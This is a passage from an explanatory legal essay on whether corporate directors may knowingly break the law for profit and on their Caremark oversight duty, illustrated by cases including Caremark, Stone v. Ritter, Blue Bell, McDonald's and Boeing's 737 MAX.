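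Bubb and Cohen turn this into a case against profitable violations. They use foreign bribery to show how legislators can know enough to forbid conduct without knowing enough to price it. The gains are fairly easy to see, since the company gets a contract and the official gets a payment. The harm includes displaced competitors, weakened courts and public bodies, and poorer economic development, and nobody can put a reliable figure on it. Legislators can still judge that the harm generally exceeds the gains, and they record that judgment in the prohibition. Directors who look only at the fine therefore ignore the best evidence they have about whether the gains from the conduct outweigh its harm to others.

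This argument goes further than the common complaint that companies too often escape detection. Multiplying a fine by ten corrects for a 10% chance of detection only if the original fine matched the harm. Bubb and Cohen therefore think companies should obey prohibitions even if regulators catch every violation.

Bubb and Cohen argue that the government shouldn't rely on raising fines until companies comply, because even a sound compliance system can't stop every employee from breaking a rule. Fines high enough to eliminate all violations would ruin companies that had made every reasonable effort to comply, and would push others to spend more on compliance than the harm justified. A duty on directors instead governs how the company makes decisions. If two boards approve the same compliance budget, one because further spending would achieve little and the other because violating the law is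 cheaper, only the second has acted in bad faith. Bubb and Cohen would make its directors pay the company's full losses from the violation, because the net loss rule lets directors treat lawbreaking as a purchase.

They argue for a general rule that companies should follow, and don't try to prove that obeying every law is better than breaking it. In the version with $5 million of harm, they could accept that this violation would do some good and still want the board to comply, because companies that choose violations by profit will do more harm than good on average. This reasoning is persuasive when directors know little about the harm, but less so when they know their plant much better than the regulator does. It also assumes that legislators made a considered judgment, which isn't true of every rule. Where legislators have set no standard, the argument gives directors no guidance.

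### Whether directors have the choice

Other critics object to directors making the calculation at all. Williams (1998), in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency*, rejected the idea that a company may choose between obeying a law and paying for the breach. One common objection is that directors lack the legitimacy to make that choice. The chemical company's neighbours have some say, through their representatives, in which risks the law allows near their homes. A board that pays the fine instead of complying replaces their representatives' decision with its own, and the neighbours had no part in choosing the board.

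In *Ultra Vires Lives!* (2001), law professor Kent Greenfield based his argument on the limits of a company's legal powers. Courts once treated illegal acts as "ultra vires", meaning beyond those powers, even when the acts served the company's interests. BC Law Magazine traces his argument to the premise that the state charters companies only for lawful purposes, which Strine later relied on in *Massey*. If Greenfield is right, the profit from an illegal act is irrelevant, just as a good price would be no defense for an employee who sold the company's headquarters without authority.

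In *Duty of Obedience*, Palmiter (2011) recalls that directors once owed a separate duty to keep the company within its charter and the law. A leading treatise still listed it first in 1946, ahead of care and loyalty. The duty faded as courts shifted their attention from the company's powers to its directors' conduct, although it survives for charities and other non-profits. Palmiter wanted courts to revive it openly and thought they had already begun to do so under the name of good faith.

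Even so, Palmiter left some room for companies to weigh fines against benefits. A delivery company that double-parks its vans has decided that prompt service is worth the fines, and he called such decisions an inescapable part of living under modern regulation. He thought that courts might defer to directors who reasonably accept a risk of illegality, but not to those who defy a clear and compelling legal command. But a ban on double-parking is also clear. It seems to differ from a rule about mine ventilation in its importance, which judges would have to assess case by case.

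### Parking tickets and Sunday laws

Trivial rules are the main difficulty for anyone who thinks that directors must always obey the law. In *Does the Corporate Director Have a Duty Always to Obey the Law?*, Beveridge (1996) noted that drivers for the delivery company UPS had run up more than $1.5 million in New York City parking tickets in 1994, and asked why nobody held UPS's directors liable. To illustrate forbidden conduct, the American Law Institute had described a trucking company that told its drivers to exceed the 55 mph speed limit. Beveridge thought this a poor choice because so many American drivers ignored that limit before its repeal.

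Beveridge was equally unimpressed by *Roth v. Robertson*, the 1909 case about an amusement park that opened illegally on Sundays. The shareholder who sued had gone along with the $800 in hush money, the park had operated in full view of the authorities, and New York's highest court struck down the Sunday law in 1976. Beveridge wanted courts to recognise degrees of wrongdoing, as they do when deciding whether to enforce an illegal contract.

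Beveridge also found no modern case holding directors liable to shareholders for breaking the law. The AT&T case, for example, ended after the appeal because the trial court had no jurisdiction over the directors. In his view, courts refused to apply the business judgment rule to lawbreaking but reached much the same result through the net loss rule and the board's control over lawsuits. *Disney* and *Massey* have since made the duty much clearer, but neither produced a judgment holding directors liable to shareholders for lawbreaking.

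The American Law Institute had tried to deal with minor violations. Its draft principles held companies to the same duty to obey the law as a natural person. *Strange Bedfellows* (Ryan, 1991) lists the exceptions: necessity, laws that have fallen into disuse, trivial breaches and open violations meant to test whether a law is valid. The institute also excused isolated cases where the liability is widely understood as a price, but it would not let companies routinely break the law and treat the penalties as "user fees". The exceptions cover a driver who double-parks once to deliver a heavy parcel, but a company that pays $1.5 million in tickets in a year is harder to excuse, even though few people would call its directors disloyal.

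Libson and Parchomovsky (2022) propose separating crimes from regulatory infractions. That would allow leniency for parking tickets, but also for many serious dangers, because regulators enforce much of safety law through civil penalties. Massey's citations for poor ventilation and missing rock dust would be hard to distinguish from parking tickets by that test alone.

The exceptions for disused laws and open test cases seem better suited to bad laws. They let a company challenge a law without hiding its conduct or deciding for itself what the harm is worth. They help less with a rule that is valid and regularly enforced but too strict for a particular plant. The company can ask the regulator for an exemption, and if it doesn't get one, it has to spend the $8 million.

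### Contracts, strict liability and regulations

If directors may treat some legal charges as prices but must obey prohibitions, courts need a way to distinguish the two. Bubb and Cohen suggest starting with the actor's state of mind. Penalties that rise for deliberate, reckless or repeated conduct are sanctions, because the increase is meant to deter. A penalty that doesn't depend on state of mind can still be a sanction, as the fine for running a red light is. With a price, the law permits the conduct on payment, and the charge varies with the amount of the conduct or the harm it causes. Delaware courts have not adopted this test, but it fits many of their decisions.

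Damages for breach of contract are the clearest case of a legal sanction that works as a price. In *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding Corp.* (2017), the Court of Chancery said that a board may choose to breach a contract if the benefits, broadly understood, exceed the costs. Suppose a company has agreed to sell a machine for $1 million, and another buyer offers $1.5 million. The first buyer can get a similar machine elsewhere for $1.2 million. If the company breaks the contract, it pays the first buyer $200,000 in damages and is still $300,000 better off. The first buyer loses nothing, so economists call this an efficient breach.

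Strict liability in tort makes a company pay for harm even when it took every reasonable precaution. A demolition company may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it handled its explosives perfectly. Bubb and Cohen treat this liability as a price, since the company may do the work so long as it pays for the damage. On that view, directors who expect some cracked walls do not breach their duty. Some criminal and regulatory offences, such as selling adulterated food, also impose strict liability, but there the law forbids the sale itself.

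Regulations generally count as law that directors may not knowingly break. *Derivative Suits and Unlawful Business Practices* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes a suit that the Court of Chancery allowed to proceed because the directors allegedly knew of a continuing regulatory violation. The court called the facts highly unusual and said the result might have been different if the law had been more complex.

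A single regulatory scheme can contain both prices and prohibitions. If a company pays a charge for each tonne it emits up to a limit and a penalty for anything above that limit, its directors may decide how much to emit within the limit but may not plan to exceed it.

### Whether negligence counts

Negligence matters most, because a company can be negligent even where no statute or regulation covers its conduct. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. If engineers warn that a leak could kill thousands of people and that a cheap valve would prevent it, a company that leaves out the valve is probably negligent, even if no regulation requires one. Gravely dangerous conduct that looks lawful may therefore already breach a legal duty.

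This is the company's negligence towards outsiders, which is different from the directors' carelessness towards the company. An exculpation clause spares the directors from paying damages for that carelessness. A board can study the valve for months, take excellent advice and still decide to leave it out.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. It requires a precaution if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Refusing to spend $8 million is negligent if it would prevent $30 million of expected harm, but not if it would prevent only $5 million. Under this formula an efficient choice isn't negligent, so a board can't defend negligence as an efficient violation. Juries usually apply the looser standard of what a reasonable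 person would have done, but that standard also lets them consider cost.

Negligence is hard to classify in Cooter's scheme. The usual remedy is compensation, which resembles a price. But a company that took reasonable care pays nothing for an accident, while one that fell slightly short may have to pay for all of it, and such a sudden jump is typical of a sanction. The law also calls the conduct a breach of duty, which suggests that it is forbidden rather than merely priced.

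The most useful authority is *In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation*, a shareholders' suit over Fox News's false claims about the 2020 election. Laster (2024) allowed the suit to continue. Fox News had lost over a third of its daytime and primetime audience after it called the election for Joe Biden. The complaint alleges that Rupert Murdoch knew the stories of rigged voting machines were baseless and let them air to win viewers back. Laster found it reasonable to infer that Murdoch had knowingly caused the company to break the law. He wrote that the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, binds a company as fully as a statute does, especially where the doctrine is as settled as defamation.

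Negligence is as well established as defamation, so Laster's words could cover it. But he was ruling on whether the suit could proceed, the defendants had not disputed the point, and the claim against Murdoch was that he had intentionally caused the company to defame people. The shareholders accused the outside directors of consciously disregarding the risk of liability for defamation, which is closer to knowing negligence, but Laster did not need to decide whether that claim was sound. The suit was still before the Delaware Court of Chancery in April 2025, when *In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation* (2025) dealt with a later stage of it.

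Negligence is hard to treat as knowing lawbreaking, partly because of its timing. A company breaks a safety regulation on the day it leaves out a required valve, but nobody can sue it for negligence until someone is hurt, so directors accused only of negligence could say they had broken no law until then. That argument is weaker if the duty to take care already applied when they made the decision, as negligence law generally assumes. In any case, a shareholder seeking damages for the company would normally sue after the accident, when the company had suffered a loss.

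The bigger obstacle is showing that directors knew the company would break the law. Reasonable care is a vague standard, and directors can honestly believe that a risk is acceptable even if a jury later disagrees. Every trucking company knows that some of its drivers will be careless. If that knowledge were enough, almost any business with accidents would be knowingly breaking the law, and judges would have to review ordinary decisions about risk. A narrower rule would cover only directors who believed that the company's precautions fell below reasonable care and chose them anyway. That rule seems consistent with Laster's reasoning, but his decision does not establish it.

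### Reckless crimes

Directors who go ahead in that state of mind may also expose the company to prosecution. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that many states have drawn on, people act recklessly when they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Causing a death in this way is manslaughter, and recklessly putting someone in danger of death or serious injury is an offence even if nobody is hurt. States differ in how far they have adopted these provisions, but where they apply they are positive law, and companies can commit crimes through the people who run them. Bubb and Cohen's test also supports treating these offences as prohibitions, since they punish a state of mind and do not put a price on the harm.

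Recklessness therefore has a stronger claim than negligence to count as "the law" that directors may not knowingly break. Shareholders could still struggle to prove that the directors knew they were breaking it. A prosecutor generally has to show that the defendant was aware of the danger, not of the statute, but the rule against knowing illegality seems to require that directors knew the conduct was unlawful, or at least consciously disregarded that possibility. A board could thus know that its plant might kill thousands of people, never ask whether running it was a crime, and argue that it had not knowingly broken any law. This would be much harder to argue if the company's lawyers had told the directors about the offence.

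## Caremark and Stone v. Ritter: the duty to find out

A rule against knowingly breaking the law gives directors a reason to avoid learning of violations. In a large company, the people who fix prices, pay bribes or skip safety checks usually work several levels below the board. Directors can reward them for results, ask few questions and truthfully say afterwards that nobody told them. Arlen (2023), in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, points out that this ignorance can make the company money, because directors who learn of a profitable violation have to stop it. Delaware courts have partly closed this loophole by imposing a duty of oversight on directors.

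### No duty to go looking

Delaware law once required much less of directors. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963) concerned an electrical equipment maker with more than 31,000 employees and 24 plants. Starting in 1956, some of its managers conspired with competitors to fix prices and rig bids to electric utilities and government agencies. The company and four employees pleaded guilty, and shareholders sued the directors to recover the company's losses.

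Department managers ordinarily set the company's prices. The fourteen directors met almost every month and reviewed profit targets, but they did not discuss the prices of particular products. They first heard of a possible problem in the summer of 1959, from newspaper stories about identical bids.

The shareholders could not show that any director had known of the conspiracy. They pointed instead to two 1937 orders in which the company had agreed not to fix the prices of certain equipment. Only three directors knew of these orders, and they had satisfied themselves that the company had never done what the orders prohibited. The court decided that the orders had given the board no warning. It held that directors may trust their subordinates until something makes them suspicious, and need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing.

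The court did say that directors could be liable if they recklessly trusted an obviously untrustworthy employee or ignored obvious danger signs, whether deliberately or through inattention. But this helped shareholders only if the danger signs had reached the board, and *Graham* did not require directors to set up a way to receive them.

### Caremark's payments to doctors

Caremark International provided treatments such as infusions and growth hormone, mostly to patients outside hospitals. Much of its revenue came from private insurers and from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. Federal law prohibited it from paying anyone to refer Medicare or Medicaid patients, but it could lawfully pay doctors for research or advice. Some of those doctors also prescribed its products.

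The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) describes what the company did to stay within the law. From 1989 it had an employee guide that banned payments for referrals, and lawyers generally reviewed the guide every year. After a federal investigation began in 1991, the company stopped paying doctors to monitor Medicare and Medicaid patients, required senior approval for each doctor's contract and set up a confidential hotline for reporting illegal conduct. In February 1993 its outside auditor reported no material weaknesses in the company's controls.

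In August 1994 a federal grand jury in Minnesota charged Caremark, two of its officers and a doctor. It accused the company of paying the doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute its growth hormone, and of disguising some of the payments as research grants and consulting fees. According to the indictment, the doctor had done almost none of the work described in his 1991 consulting contract. A second indictment, in Ohio, accused another doctor of taking $134,600 for referrals.

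Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud. It paid $29 million in criminal fines and $129.9 million to settle civil claims over the payments. Some smaller sums brought the government settlement to $164.4 million, according to *Organizational Incentives to Care About the Law* (DeMott 1997). Caremark then paid private insurers $98.5 million. The court put the total at approximately $250 million, slightly less than the sum of the government settlement and the payment to insurers.

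Shareholders brought derivative suits to recover the money from the directors, but agreed to settle for no money. Their lawyers had first asked the directors who were also officers to give up stock options, then dropped the request. Under the settlement, Caremark again promised not to pay for referrals, and agreed to tell patients in writing about its financial ties to the doctors who referred them. The board was to set up a compliance committee of four directors and discuss changes in health-care regulation twice a year.

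Chancellor William Allen, who headed the Court of Chancery, had to decide whether this settlement was fair to the company. He thought its benefits "very modest" but the claims "extremely weak", and he approved it.

### What Allen thought boards owed

Allen used the case to restate what boards must do to supervise a company. He did not need to go so far to approve the settlement, and Pollman calls this part of his opinion dicta, meaning remarks that do not bind later courts.

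He began by distinguishing between losses that result from a board's decision and losses that result from its inaction. The business judgment rule protects even a decision that a judge thinks "stupid" or "egregious", if the directors used a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company. But most of what a company does never comes before the board. Caremark's contracts with doctors showed how much money a company can lose through choices made far below its directors.

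On losses caused by directors' inaction, Allen had to deal with *Graham*, which he could not overrule as a lower-court judge. He read it narrowly, as holding only that directors may assume their employees are honest unless they have grounds for suspicion. He did not think it allowed boards to have no means of learning what was happening in the company.

Allen gave several reasons for thinking that the Delaware Supreme Court would agree with him in 1996. Its recent decisions, especially on takeovers, had taken the board's role more seriously. Boards cannot supervise a company without timely information. Federal sentencing guidelines issued in 1991 had also greatly increased the penalties for corporate crimes, while offering reductions to companies with compliance programmes. Allen thought any rational director acting in good faith would take that into account.

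He concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate. The system should allow managers and directors to reach informed judgments about "both the corporation's compliance with law and its business performance". Those words are broad enough to cover a lawful activity that could ruin the company, but Delaware courts have since almost entirely excluded business risk from oversight claims.

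Allen left the details of the system to the board's business judgment. He would hold directors liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as not even trying to set up a reasonable system. He called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on. Caremark's directors had plainly tried to set up a system, and he found essentially no evidence of a sustained failure.

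Chancellor Allen considered separately whether the directors had known the company was breaking the law, citing the amusement-park and AT&T cases for the rule against knowing illegality. But experts had told Caremark's board that its practices were lawful, though open to challenge, and he saw no evidence that the directors had been unreasonable to believe them. Under his approach, a shareholder could argue either that directors had knowingly permitted a violation or that they had failed to make a good-faith effort to learn of it.

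DeMott thought the law still protected directors too much, and argued that courts should stop presuming that directors acted in good faith once senior managers are implicated in crime. A company shapes its employees' conduct through what it rewards and punishes, and she considered directors ultimately accountable for the resulting culture. Her proposal might not have changed the result in *Caremark*, because prosecutors had agreed that no senior executive took part in the wrongdoing, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it.

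### AmSouth and the two branches

The state's highest court adopted Allen's standard ten years later, in a case about a bank called AmSouth. In 2000 a lawyer and an investment adviser asked a Tennessee branch to open accounts for people investing in medical clinics overseas. The two men were running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays investors with other investors' money. The scheme came to light in March 2002, when the monthly payments to investors stopped. At least one AmSouth employee had suspected something illegal in 2000, but the bank had not filed the reports of suspicious activity that federal law required. In 2004 AmSouth paid $40 million in fines and $10 million in civil penalties.

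In *Stone v. Ritter* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2006), AmSouth's shareholders conceded that the directors had seen no red flags, meaning warnings of possible lawbreaking or another serious problem. They argued instead that the board had failed to set up controls that would have produced such warnings. Federal regulators had found that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme lacked adequate board and management oversight.

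But a consultant's report, on which the shareholders relied, described a compliance department of nineteen people. Its head briefed the board every year, and a board committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit, saying the shareholders had tried to equate "a bad outcome with bad faith".

The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can breach the oversight duty by having "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or by setting up such a system but consciously failing to monitor it, so that they do not learn of risks or problems needing their attention. In both cases, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

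The board of a chemical company would breach the duty in the first way if it knowingly set up no means of learning about illegal discharges. It would breach the duty in the second way if reports of discharges arrived every month and the directors deliberately left them unread. Directors who read the reports and let the discharges continue would have knowingly permitted a violation.

### Why the duty became one of loyalty

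Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, so an exculpation clause could protect directors from paying damages. Caremark's charter had such a clause, and its directors relied on it when they moved to dismiss the suit. In 1995 the Court of Chancery had dismissed a similar claim against directors of Caremark's former parent, Baxter, partly because Baxter also had an exculpation clause.

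Under *Stone*, these clauses cannot protect directors from liability for breaching the duty. The court decided that the sustained failure Allen had described was a conscious disregard of one's responsibilities, which it had recognised as bad faith in *Disney*, and was therefore a breach of loyalty.

The change also made the claim harder to prove. Allen had written of violations that directors knew or "should have known" about, and *Graham* had allowed for liability when directors missed obvious danger signs through inattention. Under *Stone*, inattention is not enough for liability because it is only carelessness.

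### Whether ignorance pays

Critics say that this test rewards ignorance because it depends on the directors' state of mind. The objection is weaker than it first appears, because directors need only know that they are failing to do their duty, not that a crime has occurred. A board that deliberately avoids bad news can therefore be liable without knowing of any violation.

The objection is much stronger against a board that sets up a reporting system and learns little from it. Pollman gives the example of General Motors, which sold cars with defective ignition switches that led to deaths and serious injuries. Some engineers and other employees had known about the defect for years. Shareholders argued that the board had no adequate process for receiving information about safety risks. The Court of Chancery dismissed their suit in 2015 because GM did have a system for reporting risks to the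 board, and the shareholders were in effect arguing that it should have had a better one.

Allen argued that a demanding test for liability probably benefits shareholders because it makes capable people more willing to join boards. Caremark had about 7,000 employees in ninety branches, and its directors faced a claim for some $250 million over contracts, most of which they had never seen. If ordinary carelessness were enough for liability, many people would refuse such a job. Liability is a worse prospect now that oversight is part of the duty of loyalty because, according to Arlen, neither the company nor its insurers will cover a director's liability for bad faith.

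On the other hand, directors rarely pay anything themselves. Pollman cites a study that found only thirteen cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors (those who are not also managers) of public companies paid out of their own pockets. Courts could perhaps demand more of directors without scaring many away. But the number may be so low partly because courts demand so little, and it does not show how directors would react to a stricter test.

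### A duty that serves the public

By 2019 about a hundred Delaware cases had cited *Caremark*, but only a handful of oversight claims had survived a motion to dismiss. Pollman mentions only one judgment after a trial, against two directors who had failed to monitor a controlling shareholder's self-dealing. Some scholars had concluded that the duty was practically irrelevant.

Pollman disagrees. She thinks the oversight duty mainly expresses corporate law's respect for public law. Companies exist because the state grants them charters, and they constantly impose burdens on outsiders. Corporate law would lose legitimacy if it let directors ignore the laws that limit those burdens, and Congress might then replace more of it with federal law. In her view the duty is a "safety valve" that lets judges respond to egregious cases, while regulators and prosecutors deal with the rest.

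The duty protects the public as well as shareholders, which helps to explain why shareholders can't waive it in the company's charter, even though they might be glad to if lawbreaking were profitable. This purpose also fits the way judges handle these cases. They ask whether the directors intended or consciously disregarded a violation, not whether they treated the company fairly.

Pollman thinks that expressing respect for the law is not always enough. She finds the duty often too weak in practice and argues that it should support liability when directors are wilfully ignorant or know that their compliance efforts are insufficient. Even then, most of the duty's content would come from public law. If the legislature has not prohibited a dangerous activity, directors who fail to monitor it have shown no disrespect for any law.

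Arlen also thinks the duty should serve the public, but she faults Allen for leaving boards too much discretion. After interviewing him, she concluded that he had seen inertia and embarrassment as the main obstacle. He thought directors hesitated to set up checks that might look like an accusation against their managers, and that a duty applying to every board would keep the checks from seeming accusatory. He assumed that most directors would then choose effective systems.

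She thinks he was wrong because corporate crime is often profitable and preventing it is expensive. Directors who want to benefit shareholders therefore have a reason to choose a weak system. They can fill their meetings with reports on training and written policies without asking what violations the company has detected, although those violations are the best evidence of whether the policies work. She argues that AmSouth's directors escaped liability even though their compliance programme was badly under-resourced.

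The legal scholar Todd Haugh believes that *Caremark* improved compliance, and notes that companies' spending on it rose dramatically between 1996 and 2011. Arlen attributes the increase to other causes, including tougher enforcement against foreign bribery and new federal laws requiring compliance programmes. The timing alone doesn't show what caused the increase, and higher spending doesn't prove that companies broke the law less often.

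Arlen would not make directors liable for negligent oversight. A company's compliance depends on pay, promotion and many other choices, and she doubts that judges can tell whether directors have balanced these correctly. Directors who feared liability they could not reliably avoid might also resist looking for violations or reporting them to the authorities.

She would keep the requirement of bad faith but give directors more specific duties. They would have to set up systems for detecting suspected violations, receive regular reports on what those systems found, and oversee the investigations. Initially, these duties would cover only violations that could cause serious injury or death, or areas of law that the government regulates intensively. Judges can much more easily check whether such reports reached a board than assess a whole compliance programme.

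In her account, more information helps because the law requires directors who learn of a violation to end it. Shareholders can therefore argue that a missing report caused the company's loss. If the risk is lawful, shareholders would also have to show that the directors would have acted differently had they known about it. Many risks are profitable enough that a well-informed board would still take them. The chemical company's directors, for example, might receive an excellent report on a lawful process that could kill thousands of people and decide to continue it.

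Delaware courts have moved towards Arlen's more specific duties since 2019, in cases about companies whose products killed people.

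## Blue Bell and Boeing: boards that did not watch over safety

Blue Bell Creameries is one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015 its products became contaminated with listeria, a bacterium that can grow in cold, damp places and cause fatal infections. Three people died. The company recalled all of its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

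A shareholder sued Blue Bell's directors for failing to oversee food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, in an opinion by Strine (2019), who was by then Chief Justice.

### What managers knew and the board did not

Paul Kruse, whose family had run Blue Bell since 1919, was its chief executive, and his cousin Greg Bridges was in charge of operations. At this stage of the case, the court had to accept the specific facts in the complaint, which drew on the company's records.

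Inspectors had found problems for years. In July 2009 inspectors from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into cartons at the Texas plant. They returned in May 2010 and cited ten violations, including another drip, and noted a spider and its web near the ingredients. State inspectors in Alabama found standing water and open tank lids. In 2012 inspectors found that the Oklahoma plant had failed to maintain the conditions needed to minimise contamination.

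Blue Bell then began to find listeria itself, with five positive tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Some of the 2014 results came from an outside laboratory and involved consecutive samples, which suggested that the company's cleaning was not removing the bacteria.

The board's minutes mention none of these tests, even though the directors met on 29 January 2014, days after the laboratory had twice reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant. In April, Bridges told them about a good report from the state environmental regulator. In September he said that a sanitation audit had gone well, which was the board's only recorded discussion of food safety before the recalls began.

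On 13 February 2015 Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its ice cream. The directors met six days later but did not discuss it. They first heard about the problem on 25 February, two days after the company started a limited recall, and they left the response to managers. In March health officials linked infections in Kansas to the Texas plant, and the company recalled more products. The board passed a resolution supporting management and encouraging staff to make wholesome ice cream. The company recalled all its products on 20 April. Eight adults in Kansas and Texas had fallen ill, including the three who died.

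With its plants closed, Blue Bell ran short of cash. An investment fund provided a $125 million credit line and bought a $100 million warrant, which gave it the right to acquire 42% of the company. The rescue diluted the existing shareholders' stakes.

### Why food regulation and operations reports were not enough

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the suit. It noted that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, used an outside laboratory and auditor, and had managers who regularly reported to the board on operations. The court thought the shareholder was really complaining that these controls had worked badly, which the oversight duty does not cover.

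Strine looked instead at the board's own oversight procedures. Blue Bell had no board committee responsible for food safety, no regular time for directors to discuss it, and no standing instruction for managers to report safety problems to the board. From these facts and what the minutes omitted, he found it reasonable to infer that the directors had made no effort to monitor food safety.

The directors replied that the FDA and state regulators already required safety controls and regularly inspected the plants. Strine did not think this showed any oversight by the board, because routine food regulations usually tell managers how to run a plant. Managers can distribute the required manual and receive every inspection report without the directors learning about either. He also called Blue Bell's compliance nominal, and inspectors had found the same kinds of faults year after year.

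He gave the operations reports little weight because managers probably mention some operational matter at every board meeting of every company. If that were enough, no board could fail the test, and the oversight duty would be "a chimera". A board needs some way of learning about the particular danger. AmSouth's directors had a way of learning about money laundering, so the bank's shareholders lost their suit.

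The ruling still leaves boards a great deal of freedom. Strine wrote that the court was judging only whether the directors had tried to create a system, not how well it had worked. If Blue Bell's board had set aside half an hour every quarter for food safety, and Bridges had used the time to describe favourable audits, the suit might well have failed. Arlen's complaint that directors can fill their meetings with uninformative reports still largely holds after *Marchand*. A standing order to report every positive listeria test would have been more useful, and Strine thought that a reasonable reporting system might have led the company to fix its plants.

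The shareholder could make this case because he had used his right to inspect company records before suing. If the minutes do not mention a matter, judges may infer at the pleading stage that the board never discussed it. Directors therefore have good reason to schedule and record discussions of safety, although better minutes do not necessarily make a company's products safer.

The shareholder also accused Kruse and Bridges of knowingly disregarding the risk of contamination. The Court of Chancery had dismissed that claim because directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes seemed independent enough to decide whether to sue the two managers. One of the eight votes belonged to W.J. Rankin, who had started as an assistant to Kruse's father in 1981 and risen to chief financial officer. The Kruse family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 and put Rankin's name on a college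 building. Strine doubted that Rankin could decide impartially whether to sue Kruse, and without his vote the claim against both managers could proceed as well.

### "Mission critical" risks

Strine held that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor its company's "central compliance risks", and called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell. Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, so it could not survive if customers thought its product might kill them.

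A risk's importance helps a court judge the directors' state of mind. Nobody at Blue Bell recorded a decision to keep the board ignorant of listeria, so the court had to infer bad faith from the circumstances. Shapira describes the risk's centrality to the business as one of the markers judges use to make that inference. A large company's directors can't follow every legal risk and may honestly leave a minor one to managers. It is much harder to believe that an ice cream company's directors honestly overlooked whether its ice cream was safe to eat.

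Laster clarified in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that *Marchand* had not added "mission critical" to the things shareholders must prove. Restaurant workers had filed complaints with the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and in September 2018 they staged a one-day strike in ten cities. Shareholders accused the company's directors of ignoring the problem.

In his ruling of 1 March 2023, Laster treated how central a risk was to the business as evidence of bad faith, not as a separate requirement. The D&O Diary (2023) reports that he began from the principle that directors cannot act loyally if they "consciously ignore evidence" of harm to the company. A serious warning may therefore require a response even when it concerns a less important part of the business.

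The directors still won because, once they knew about the harassment, they had hired consultants, revised policies and introduced new training. Laster did not ask whether these measures were the best available, because a good-faith response satisfies the duty even if it works poorly. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Dismisses Director Oversight Claims Related to Mission Critical Risk* notes that he dismissed the rest of the suit on the same day.

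Whether a risk is central to the company's business may still decide many cases in practice. Bubb and Cohen find that a compliance risk peripheral to the business ordinarily supports no claim, however serious the violation. They object that this test measures what is at stake for the company, while the laws in question mostly protect other people.

Suppose a chemical company earns 2% of its revenue from a pesticide plant that could poison the nearest town. If the directors ignore reports of illegal leaks, the plant's small size should not protect them from liability after *McDonald's*. They can more easily say that they left a minor operation to its managers if no reports reach them, and a court may believe them. At Blue Bell, the interests of the company and the public coincided, because an ice cream maker that poisons its customers will soon go out of business.

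### Officers' duty to report

Five weeks earlier, in the first of the McDonald's rulings, Laster had extended the oversight duty to officers. Goodwin (2023) calls this the first Delaware decision to do so expressly. The defendant was David Fairhurst, who headed the company's human resources department from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders said he had ignored signs of widespread harassment and had harassed employees himself. He argued that Delaware law recognised oversight claims only against directors.

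Laster disagreed in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). A board meets only a few times a year and depends on officers for most of what it knows, so a duty limited to directors would leave out the people best placed to notice trouble. Officers owe the duty for matters within their areas of responsibility, as Duane Morris (2023) explains. A head of human resources, for example, must watch for harassment but does not normally have to monitor the company's accounts. Officers must also report serious warnings to their superiors or the board. Like directors, they are liable only if they acted in bad faith.

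Blue Bell's directors could say that nobody had told them about the listeria, but the managers who received the test results could not. Under *McDonald's*, deliberately keeping such results from the board could itself be a breach of the oversight duty.

The extension did not help McDonald's shareholders, because they had sued Fairhurst without first asking the board to do so. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* ended the claim on that ground. The directors no longer faced a serious prospect of liability, so they could decide whether the company should sue him. An officer can therefore breach the duty and still escape a derivative suit if most of the board is independent and prefers not to sue.

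### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after take-off and killed 157.

Boeing had developed the aircraft to compete with a more fuel-efficient model from Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single sensor, so a faulty reading could activate it when it wasn't needed. Boeing had not explained the software properly to pilots or to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. In both crashes the software repeatedly forced the nose down.

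Zurn (2021) allowed an oversight claim against the directors to proceed in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*, following *Marchand* closely. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mostly financial risk. The directors did not regularly discuss safety, and they had no system that required managers to report on it or brought them employees' safety complaints. Managers reported on safety only when they chose to, usually while discussing production or strategy.

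Boeing had many safety procedures below board level, with engineers and review panels to apply them. As at Blue Bell, these did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. Boeing is a harder case in one respect, because the board of a company with many thousands of engineers has better reasons to leave technical matters to staff. But the directors did not have to understand the software to ask for regular reports on whether the company's aircraft were safe.

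Zurn treated the first crash as a red flag. Shapira finds that courts look at how clear a warning was and how directly it relates to the later harm. The loss of a new aircraft with everyone on board is about as clear as a warning can be, and it related directly to the second crash because the same software contributed to both.

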